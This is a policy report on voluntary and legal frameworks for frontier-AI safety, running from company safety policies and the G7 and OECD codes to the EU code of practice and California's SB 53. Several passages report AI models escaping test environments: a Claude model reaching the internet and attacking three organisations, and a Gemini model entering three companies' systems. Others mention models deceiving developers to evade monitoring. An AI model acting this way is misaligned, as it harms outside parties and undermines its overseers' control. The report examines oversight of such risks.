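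Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. The new policy's clearest improvement is that it makes such reports routine. Several times a year, Anthropic now publishes its view of the total risk from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

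Anthropic believes the original policy did some good by pushing it to build filters that block dangerous questions about weapons, and by encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. The filters are better evidence of the policy's effect, since Anthropic can describe how the policy led to them. California has since given some frameworks more force by requiring large developers to follow the ones they publish.

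### Grades and missing reports

METR compares what the frameworks contain without grading them, but two other nonprofits have given scores. SaferAI, a French organisation, rated companies in 2025 on how they identify, analyse and reduce risks, and on how they govern that process. Anthropic scored highest (35%), followed by OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%), and SaferAI classed all five as weak.

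In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published an expert panel's grades for eight companies. The panel used 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba received a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI systems far more capable than today's.

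The same companies lead both rankings, but SaferAI scored Google DeepMind below Meta, while the institute's panel scored it well above. One likely reason is that SaferAI concentrated on risk management, while the panel also considered matters such as current harms. Both sets of grades came before Anthropic's rewrite and Google DeepMind's latest version, so they cannot show whether those changes were improvements.

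A good framework is of little use if the company does not publish what it finds. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published a first, short safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and launched Grok 4 in July without a safety report. It published the final framework and the report in August. Each company decided for itself which releases needed a report and when to publish it. A late report can still inform researchers, but it cannot influence the decision to release.

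### What the Frontier Model Forum adds

The Frontier Model Forum gives the largest American developers a place to compare methods. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. Google DeepMind lists the Forum's technical reports among the work that informed its framework, and OpenAI considers the Forum's advice when deciding which dangers to track. OpenAI also cited the Forum when explaining why it would share its detailed biological attack scenarios with selected outsiders but not with the public.

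The Forum has much less authority over its members than INPO has over nuclear plants. INPO inspects every site and reports its grades to the other chief executives, whereas none of the three frameworks gives the Forum a role in judging whether a company has followed its own rules. That is a missed opportunity, especially for Anthropic, whose remaining promises to delay depend on how far ahead it is and how safe its competitors are. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. If members had to show one another their evidence, each could more easily tell when its own conditions applied, and would find it harder to claim that a rival's carelessness had released it from its promises.

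## The G7 code of conduct and national codes in Canada, China and Britain

On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code is open to any developer of the most advanced systems, including universities and public bodies. Governments wrote it to guide developers until regulation was in place, and they set no penalty for ignoring it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum do not have to show one another how they test their models, but several have answered a public questionnaire on the subject, which is based on the code.

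### What the eleven actions cover

Eight of the code's eleven actions closely match the commitments that companies had made at the White House three months earlier.

| G7 action | Nearest White House commitment |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks, including before release | Testing models |
| 2. Find and fix weaknesses and misuse after release | Rewarding outsiders who report flaws |
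| 3. Publish systems' abilities, limits and proper uses | Public reports |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Sharing information about risks |
| 5. Write, apply and disclose risk management policies | None |
| 6. Invest in security | Protecting model weights |
| 7. Help users identify AI-made content | Marking audio and images |
| 8. Put research on risks first | Research on risks to society |
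| 9. Build AI for problems such as climate change and health | The same |
| 10. Help develop international technical standards | None |
| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

Inflection AI, one of the July signatories, welcomed the overlap and argued in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the new code would make the White House commitments work globally. Of the three additions, the code's fifth action matters most for risk evaluation. When the G7 published the code, Anthropic was the only company with a safety framework.

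Under the first action, developers should test their systems at several points, especially before release. They should use independent testers as well as their own staff, and keep track of the data, processes and decisions behind each system. The G7 listed seven kinds of risk. Five closely follow the risks that companies had promised the White House they would test for, with small additions such as models that train other models. The other two are threats to democracy and human rights, and the danger of one event setting off a chain reaction that affects a whole city or field of activity.

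The code contains no capability thresholds. The G7 wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", which is closer to a red line than anything in the White House commitments, but it did not define "substantial". A company that found its model could help a novice make a pathogen would have to decide for itself whether the risk was substantial enough to stop development or deployment.

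The G7 softened instructions in its code more than a dozen times with "as appropriate", "where appropriate" or a close variant. Even the list of seven risks applies only "as appropriate". Some flexibility is sensible, since a start-up with a modest model does not need Google's testing programme. But two developers of equally dangerous models could do very different amounts of testing and both claim to follow the code.

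The code had a wider reach than any national one because many governments backed it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the package it belongs to as the first of its kind agreed by G7 leaders and a promising sign of international alignment. A company that works in several countries can prepare one set of policies instead of seven. The code's wording is vague partly because governments with different plans all had to accept it. The European Union was about to agree on a binding AI law, while the United States was relying mainly on companies' promises. The code lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way. But the number of governments does not explain all of the vagueness, because the White House also set no thresholds when it negotiated with companies on its own.

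### The OECD's questionnaire

In the code, the G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring whether organisations followed it. The OECD launched the resulting seven-part reporting framework in February 2025. In the first part, companies explain how they define and classify risks and how they test for them, for example by red-teaming. The last part, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025), covers topics such as how companies support digital literacy. The OECD publishes the answers in full and invites companies to update them every year.

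Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. A company could answer the question on red-teaming with two sentences of generalities and still pass. The OECD also warns that taking part does not mean an organisation complies with any other framework.

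The first reports were due by 15 April 2025. The OECD had analysed 20 by September, and the first round produced 25 in all, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon took part, as did Japanese companies such as NTT, Fujitsu and Hitachi and some research and educational institutions. Amazon's report was 23 pages long, Hitachi's was 18, and that of ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, was 10.

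The OECD's own analysis found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The evidence shows only that organisations willing to fill in the questionnaire say they are taking such steps. Organisations with the weakest practices had the least reason to take part, and nobody checked the answers.

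*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American think tank Brookings, examined the first round using the reports, surveys and interviews. It found that the flexible format had attracted a wide range of organisations, and that writing a report had benefited them internally. But the same flexibility made the reports hard to compare, and it was unclear who was supposed to read them. The study recommended stronger checks on the information.

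The reports would be easier to compare if the OECD asked for specific facts, such as how many outsiders tested a model, for how long, and what result would have stopped its release. They already improve on the yearly self-assessments in Responsible Care's early years because the public can read them, so an employee or journalist who knows that an answer is false can point it out.

The second version, which the OECD launched on 2 June 2026, invites reports from companies that deploy or supply AI systems as well as those that develop them. Reports received by 1 September 2026 were to feed into the next analysis. The organisations that the OECD (2026) named at the launch included OpenAI, the online clothes retailer Zalando and the advertising company Criteo. A retailer's account of its shopping assistant may be useful to other retailers, but it adds nothing to what is known about frontier models,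 and a wider mix of organisations will make the reports even harder to compare.

### National codes with and without a law

Canada, China and Britain each have a code of their own, and the three differ most in the law that stands beside them.

| | Canada, September 2023 | China, December 2024 | Britain, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | The federal government | An industry alliance within a state-backed research institute | A charity, in confidential talks with companies and others |
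| Who joined | Mostly Canadian companies | 17 technology companies | Accounts differ |
| Progress reports | None required | Companies' own accounts | None required |
| Binding AI law | The planned law failed in 2025 | Rules on generative AI since 2023 | No general AI law |

Canada's code for generative AI could be more specific in places than the G7's because the government was writing for one country. Developers of publicly available systems promised several layers of checks, including a third-party audit before release. The G7 code included independent testing among its methods but did not call for an audit. Canada's code did not specify what auditors had to examine, and it did not make anyone responsible for confirming that an audit had taken place.

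The government meant the code to apply until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, and the worst offences could have brought fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. It died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and cancelled unfinished bills.

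The code remained in place after the bill failed, and in March 2025 the government published a guide to following it and announced six more signatories, including Intel. But without the bill, signatories no longer had a coming law to prepare for. At least one has since done more than the code required. OpenText, a Canadian software company that was among the first to sign, joined the OECD's reporting scheme in May 2026, according to BriefGlance's *OpenText Joins OECD's Global AI Reporting Framework* (2026).

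Chinese companies, by contrast, were already subject to binding rules when they made their commitments. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. These rules focus on the content a system may produce for its users, while the voluntary commitments also cover dangers that content rules can miss.

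The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, the body behind them, had published a similar draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in May 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019) described the pledge's contents as relatively general. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute that answers to the industry ministry, so the code is not purely a private-sector effort.

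AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories, and DeepSeek also signed. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and do safety research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the language very similar to that of the Seoul commitments, including on red-teaming for severe threats and openness about what frontier models can and cannot do. But the Chinese companies did not adopt Seoul's most demanding promise, which was to set thresholds and hold back any model that crosses them.

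In July 2025, signatories including DeepSeek published accounts of what they had done. That month, the academy and several partners also released an expanded framework, with new material on international cooperation and the risks of frontier models. No company had signed the new version when it appeared, because it described work still to be done. The academy said it would put the framework into practice through disclosure and testing. If it tests the companies' claims and publishes the results, China's scheme will have a check that the OECD's lacks.

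Opinions differ on how significant these efforts are. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says China's work on catastrophic risks has barely begun, but that the network of institutions that hosted the July launch could become important. Unlike Canadian companies, the signatories need the state's permission to offer many of their products, and the alliance is close to the state, which gives them a reason to take their promises seriously.

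### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain's code began with a meeting that King Charles III held in September 2026 at Dumfries House in Scotland with AI leaders including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that runs discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ditchley then developed the text in confidential talks with the participants. Ditchley published the ten principles on 4 December.

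Reports disagree about whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) cites AI Weekly, which reported that no company had formally signed and that royal sources spoke only of "voluntary support". The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) fits the second account better, because it lists no signatories and describes people from those companies and Amazon as participants who contributed to the work. OpenAI's George Osborne publicly welcomed the principles, which is weaker than promising to follow them.

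Few of the ten give an outsider anything to test.

| Principle | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is an essential engine of human progress | Nothing, because it is an opinion and not a duty |
| 2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense | Nothing, without a definition of prudence |
| 3. AI must serve people and the environment | A data centre's emissions, but with no limit to compare them with |
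| 4. Power carries responsibility and should be accountable | Whether a company answers to any outside body |
| 5. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are ultimate | Whether people can appeal to a human |
| 6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital | Nothing, because it only sets the scope of the others |
| 7. AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design | Whether a company publishes its test results, but not whether a system is safe enough |
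| 8. Benefits and burdens should be shared fairly | Nothing, without a definition of fairness |
| 9. AI should create more fulfilling and dignified work | Surveys of workers, though the cause of any change would be hard to establish |
| 10. AI should widen education for young and disadvantaged people | Whether a company runs such schemes, but not how much is enough |

The fifth principle is the easiest to test because the document gives some detail about it. People should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). A patient whose hospital used AI to refuse a treatment could find out whether such an appeal exists. But the hospital would have to provide it, and the companies that helped write the principles mostly sell AI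 to hospitals and courts but don't run these institutions.

The second principle is the closest to risk evaluation, but it is one of the least specific. It requires developers to address the technology's unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The principles set out no test for such risks and no point at which a company should stop, so any frontier developer could describe its present conduct as prudent.

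Supporters could fairly reply that this is the wrong standard. Ditchley wanted to state values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to design a system of regulation. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) quotes Hassabis praising the project because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values. Thesis9 also sees a practical use, since campaigners and politicians can quote the principles at a company that later ignores them. That would work best where the breach is easy to see, as when a company blocks human appeals or manipulates children, but it would do little about a company that tested a dangerous model badly.

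Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decide what happens. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to make more of those decisions. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a larger group of major economies that includes China, and he hopes its leaders will ratify a global agreement on AI at their summit in Manchester in November 2027, though he has also warned that waiting until then would be too slow. A G20 agreement would reach companies that the G7 code does not, but the United States and China would both have to accept its wording, and the G7's members could not agree on a single threshold even though they are allies.

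## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union also has a code for frontier models, but a company that refuses to sign it still has legal duties under the AI Act. The Act took effect in August 2024 and applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever the company is based.

### The duties behind the code

Since 2 August 2025 the Act has covered general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and are built into other companies' products. Providers must write technical documentation, tell the companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits, follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

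Providers have further duties if a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most advanced models that could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. They must test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

Lawmakers chose computing power as the first test. A model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless its provider shows otherwise. A common rough estimate of the operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*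 reproduces a statement by the experts who wrote the code's safety rules, who said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission, which enforces these rules, to use its power to change the threshold.

The Act describes the duties only in general terms, and the code of practice supplies the detail. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls following the code the "default and straightforward" way to show compliance, but the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Only a formal European technical standard would create a legal presumption that a company complies, and the Commission had not requested one for these models when the code came out.

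The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems outside its strictly regulated "high-risk" category, such as spam filters. A company that joins one agrees to follow some of the high-risk rules or to pursue aims such as saving energy, but faces no penalty under the Act if it breaks that promise. However, a frontier developer that ignores the code of practice may be breaking the law unless it meets its duties in some other way.

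### The safety chapter as a procedure

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last deals with systemic risk, through ten commitments. When it came out, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models (CSET, 2025).

A signatory first writes a safety framework, as companies had promised to do in Seoul, and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and it must include the company's forecast of when its models will reach the next level of danger. IBM and Mistral AI made the Seoul promise but were missing from METR's list of published frameworks. Both have signed the EU code, so each would have to give the AI Office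 a framework if it offered a model with systemic risk.

The company then runs lighter tests throughout the model's life and a full assessment before release.

| Step | What the code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify systemic risks | Four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Which other risks count as systemic |
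| Analyse them | State-of-the-art testing and an estimate of each risk | The particular tests and methods |
| Decide whether they are acceptable | Written criteria and a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable |
| Apply safeguards | A new assessment if the risk was too high | Which safeguards to use |
| Report to the AI Office | A report on each model, with reasons for going ahead | How to argue that the risk is acceptable |
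| Bring in outside evaluators | Outside testing, with two exceptions | Whom to appoint |
| Report serious incidents | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | How to investigate what happened |

The code's compulsory list of risks requires some companies to do more than their own policies do. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its own framework, but as a signatory it must assess harmful manipulation for the AI Office. Anthropic's own policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, but the code requires it to decide what level of that risk it will accept.

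The code gives companies the most freedom in deciding how much risk is acceptable. A signatory normally divides each risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The code does not define these tiers, so one company could decide that helping a novice make a known pathogen is unacceptable, while another could set its limit at helping an expert design a new one. Both would have followed the procedure. The AI Office can question a company's reasons, and it could argue that a very lax threshold breaches the Act's duty to reduce systemic risk, but it has not yet tested that argument in a case.

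A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risk meets the criteria it has set. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the risk again. This is close to the Seoul promise, but the company now has to defend its criteria to a regulator. It would also have to justify any exception, like the ones in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, for times when rivals are careless.

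The AI Office should receive the report on a model by the day the model is released, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and take up to 15 more working days to finish. This deadline is an improvement on voluntary reports, which have sometimes come weeks after release. The report must explain why the company went ahead and what would invalidate its reasoning. The AI Office does not approve releases, so a company can release a model before any official has read the report. The public is entitled to less information, since signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

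The code's rule on outside evaluators is stricter than those in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which leave the decision to the company. Under the code, a company can skip outside testing only if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

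The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories agree that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

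Parts of the code are hard to interpret, including its eighth commitment, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk. In October 2026, more than a year after companies began signing the code, the European Commission published a legal analysis of this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The analysis concentrates on the duty to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. It includes a detailed checklist because companies most needed clarification on this duty.

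### How the code was written

The idea for the code came from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the Act, they opposed binding rules for these models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". In closed talks, negotiators kept legal duties but added a code to explain them. Neither the Parliament nor the member states had included such a code in their earlier proposals.

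The AI Office ran the drafting. It received 427 responses to a consultation in the summer of 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. It appointed 13 independent experts, most of them from institutions outside the EU, to write the text without pay. AI companies attended special workshops with the experts, while other participants mostly had to address them in writing or at four large meetings where few people had time to speak. The Act partly supports this difference in treatment, because it invites companies to help draw up a code and others to "support the process".

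The drafts changed a great deal in eight months.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of proposed measures |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, with performance indicators |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | Separate sections by subject; 16 commitments on systemic risk |
| Final | 10 July 2025 | Three separate chapters; 10 commitments on systemic risk |

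The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its changes as mainly simplifying and clarifying, but some altered what companies would have to do. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the risks that every company had to assess to a list of risks for companies to consider. Under the final text, companies must look at possible harms to fundamental rights but decide for themselves whether any of them is systemic. Other changes added duties. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the third draft exempted open-source developers from a rule on copyright infringement by users, whereas the final version requires them to warn users against infringement.

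*The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article written after the code's second draft, argued that technical drafting was hiding policy choices. It focused on gaps in the Act that leave the AI Office and the Commission wide discretion. For instance, the Commission can give a code "general validity", a term lawmakers did not define. General validity might make the code binding on companies that never signed it, much as Germany can extend a wage agreement to a whole industry. If a code is inadequate, the Commission can also choose whether to write common rules of its own.

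The charge is partly fair. Whether a company must look for discrimination is a political question, and 13 unelected experts had a large part in answering it. They also signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission, so outsiders can't easily learn why the text changed. But the experts published three drafts for comment and consulted members of the European Parliament on each. They also could not give the code legal effect. The Commission and a board of national representatives did that by finding it adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. The deeper problem is that the Act is vague, so someone had to make these choices afterwards.

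The article also proposed splitting the code by subject, so that easier parts could move ahead and companies could combine different parts. The final version has separate chapters, and one company made use of this.

### Who signed and who refused

The code had 26 signatories at the start of August 2025 (Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter (European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on it. The drop matters little for frontier safety, since the best-known of the original signatories remained.

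Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the code contains many specific steps that the Act does not spell out. But the code was meant to explain general duties in detail, and a company that thinks a step goes too far may try to satisfy the Act in another way.

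xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It accepted that part of the code promotes AI safety, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and its copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Google signed all three chapters while warning that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences.

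Objections to the copyright rules help explain why xAI signed the safety chapter even though it disliked the rest of the code. Frontier developers already had safety frameworks or had promised to write them, so part of the work was familiar. Copyright rules affect the data they train on, and copyright holders with money at stake are ready to sue. xAI's choice is also some evidence against the idea that companies resist every rule on catastrophic risk more than ordinary commercial regulation.

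The Commission promises companies that sign the code more trust and a lighter administrative burden. It says it will focus on whether they follow the code, while companies that do not sign must explain their own methods and may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also count a company's commitments under the code in the company's favour when deciding on a fine. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

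### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, companies had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not punish them for breaches. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2026, although the EU had by then amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

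The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the Commission caught only one breach in ten, the average fine per breach would be at most €60 million, and a company might accept that to release a model a month before its rivals. Losing access to the European market would be a much stronger deterrent.

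Catching breaches takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the code's drafters had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit, and for better pay and faster hiring to compete with Britain's AI Security Institute. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could bring it evidence that a small team would not find alone.

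The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

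The AI Office soon faced a harder case when two companies that had signed the code disclosed accidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and Anthropic then reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI break-in from a company's blog post. According to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI also notified the AI Office. Herbosch considers this incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be.

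Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after deciding that their voluntary disclosures were insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). In November the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The White House commitments of 2023 had given no official the power to demand such answers.

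On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not announced a fine against anyone under these rules.

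The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research and both accidents happened during internal testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts doubt that the Act goes that far. Signatories to the code, however, agree to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release. This makes it awkward for OpenAI or Anthropic to argue that internal testing was never part of their responsibilities. But the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, and a voluntary code cannot extend what the Act covers.

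The outcome will affect others. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). If the research exemption covers all these cases, the EU's rules would apply least to the stage when several of this year's accidents happened.

Campaigners also worry that regulators rely too much on what companies tell them. An open letter from several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, for example about how much computing power they used and how their models performed in tests (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but under draft procedural rules, six kinds of investigative step would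 each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### How voluntary signing is in practice

Meta's refusal to sign is the best evidence that companies have a choice. More than a year later it remains outside the code, and the Commission has not publicly penalised it for that. Companies can sign at any time, and xAI signed only the chapter it wanted. Signing does not give a company immunity. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, yet their accidents may make them the first companies to face formal investigations.

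The Act requires a company that serves European customers to manage systemic risk whether or not it signs the code, so the American complaint about coercion applies to the Act rather than the code. A company can avoid that duty only by keeping its models off the European market, but it can choose how to prove that it complies.

Companies may be losing some of their freedom to reject the code. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, concludes from the August requests that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with "its three chapters another way" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If that is right, officials are using the code to judge companies that rejected it. Meta can afford lawyers and engineers to show that a different method works as well. A smaller company would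 probably find it cheaper to sign, even if it disagreed with parts of the text. Some lawyers think the Commission could remove the remaining choice by giving the code general validity, but so far it has only found the code adequate.

Companies are therefore under considerable pressure to sign, but Short and Toffel found that firms are less likely to keep promises they made under threat. Close monitoring helps. European companies signed when fines were a year away, so much depends on whether a small AI Office can monitor them closely enough. Even under close supervision, signatories could still propose how much risk is acceptable, and they have more say on that question than their regulator until the Commission successfully challenges a threshold.

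## American laws that hold companies to their own promises

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. California and New York have filled part of the gap with laws that build on the safety frameworks companies had already written. Large developers still choose most of their own rules, but in California they break the law if they ignore them. Older laws against deceiving the public can also apply when a company breaks its promises.

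### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. He had vetoed a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, the year before. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties, including publishing a framework, apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a start-up could train a model as capable as OpenAI's without having to publish one.

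A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The act covers three kinds of incident: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and a model evading the control of its developer or user.

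The company must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. It must explain how it sets its thresholds but can set them as high as it likes, and the act sets no minimum amount of outside testing. The company can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

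The act is stricter about disclosure. By the day it releases a new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. A company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the full version for five years. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework, although the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

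Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term is narrowly defined. It covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen or altered model weights or a loss of control, and harm caused when a catastrophic risk materialises. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. From 2027 the office will send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary each year.

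Outsiders will struggle to tell whether a company has followed its framework, so whistleblower protection is very important. According to the official digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer may not punish covered employees for giving the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager information they reasonably believe shows a serious danger or a breach of the act. An employee could therefore report that the company had skipped a test required by its framework, even if nobody had been hurt. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

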